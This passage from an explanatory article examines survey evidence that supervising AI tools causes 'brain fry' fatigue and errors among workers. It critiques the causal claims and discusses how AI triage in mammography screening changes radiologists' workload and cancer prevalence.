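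Workers who answered yes reported 11% more minor errors, 39% more major errors and 33% more decision fatigue than the others, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026). Minor errors were easy to correct, while major ones had consequences for safety, outcomes or important decisions. The 39% is a relative difference, so it could mean about 7 errors instead of 5, or 70 instead of 50.

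Overseeing AI was the most tiring way of using it. CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI use avoiding brain fry and reducing burnout* reports that work requiring a lot of oversight, such as monitoring several AI agents, was associated with 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Brain fry also varied by job, affecting 26% of marketing workers. Legal staff had some of the lowest rates, even though lawyers have to check AI output carefully.

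BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* describes brain fry as something that can increase errors, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish this. A worker with too many projects may use more AI, feel more exhausted and make more mistakes, all because of the workload. The errors could also come first, if a serious mistake leaves someone exhausted and they blame the AI. People can report only the errors they noticed, so those who check most carefully may report more fatigue and more errors, even if fewer of their errors reach a client.

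To separate these explanations, a company could randomly assign staff to supervise one, three or six AI agents for a month, and have graders who do not know the assignments count the errors in the finished work. Until then, the survey is good evidence that some people find supervising AI exhausting, but weak evidence of how the exhaustion affects their work.

### Could AI make professionals less tired?

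AI can also take over work that tires people. In the same survey, workers who used it to reduce routine and repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores, but CHRO Association notes that they did not have less mental fatigue. Burnout is lasting emotional and physical exhaustion from work, whereas brain fry is a short-term overload of thinking. A person could therefore feel better about the job and still be too mentally tired by four o'clock to check a contract properly. The burnout finding has the same weakness as the one on errors, since people who are less burnt out may have more energy to find good uses for AI.

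In radiology, the saving in work is better established, because AI support cut the reading workload by 44% in the Swedish screening trial. *Errors in Radiology* argues that shorter reading times would relieve visual fatigue and so reduce errors. But Taylor-Phillips and Stinton point out that if AI removes the easy normal images, the rest will be harder, which may make reading more tiring.

Removing those images would also make cancer more common among the rest, which could help readers find it. Suppose 6 of 1,000 women have cancer and an AI correctly sets aside 700 mammograms that show none. The radiologist then reads 300 mammograms, and 2% of them show cancer instead of 0.6%. The radiologist's day will probably be less tiring than before if the clinic lets them stop after those 300, but it may well be more tiring if the clinic fills it with 1,000 difficult mammograms.
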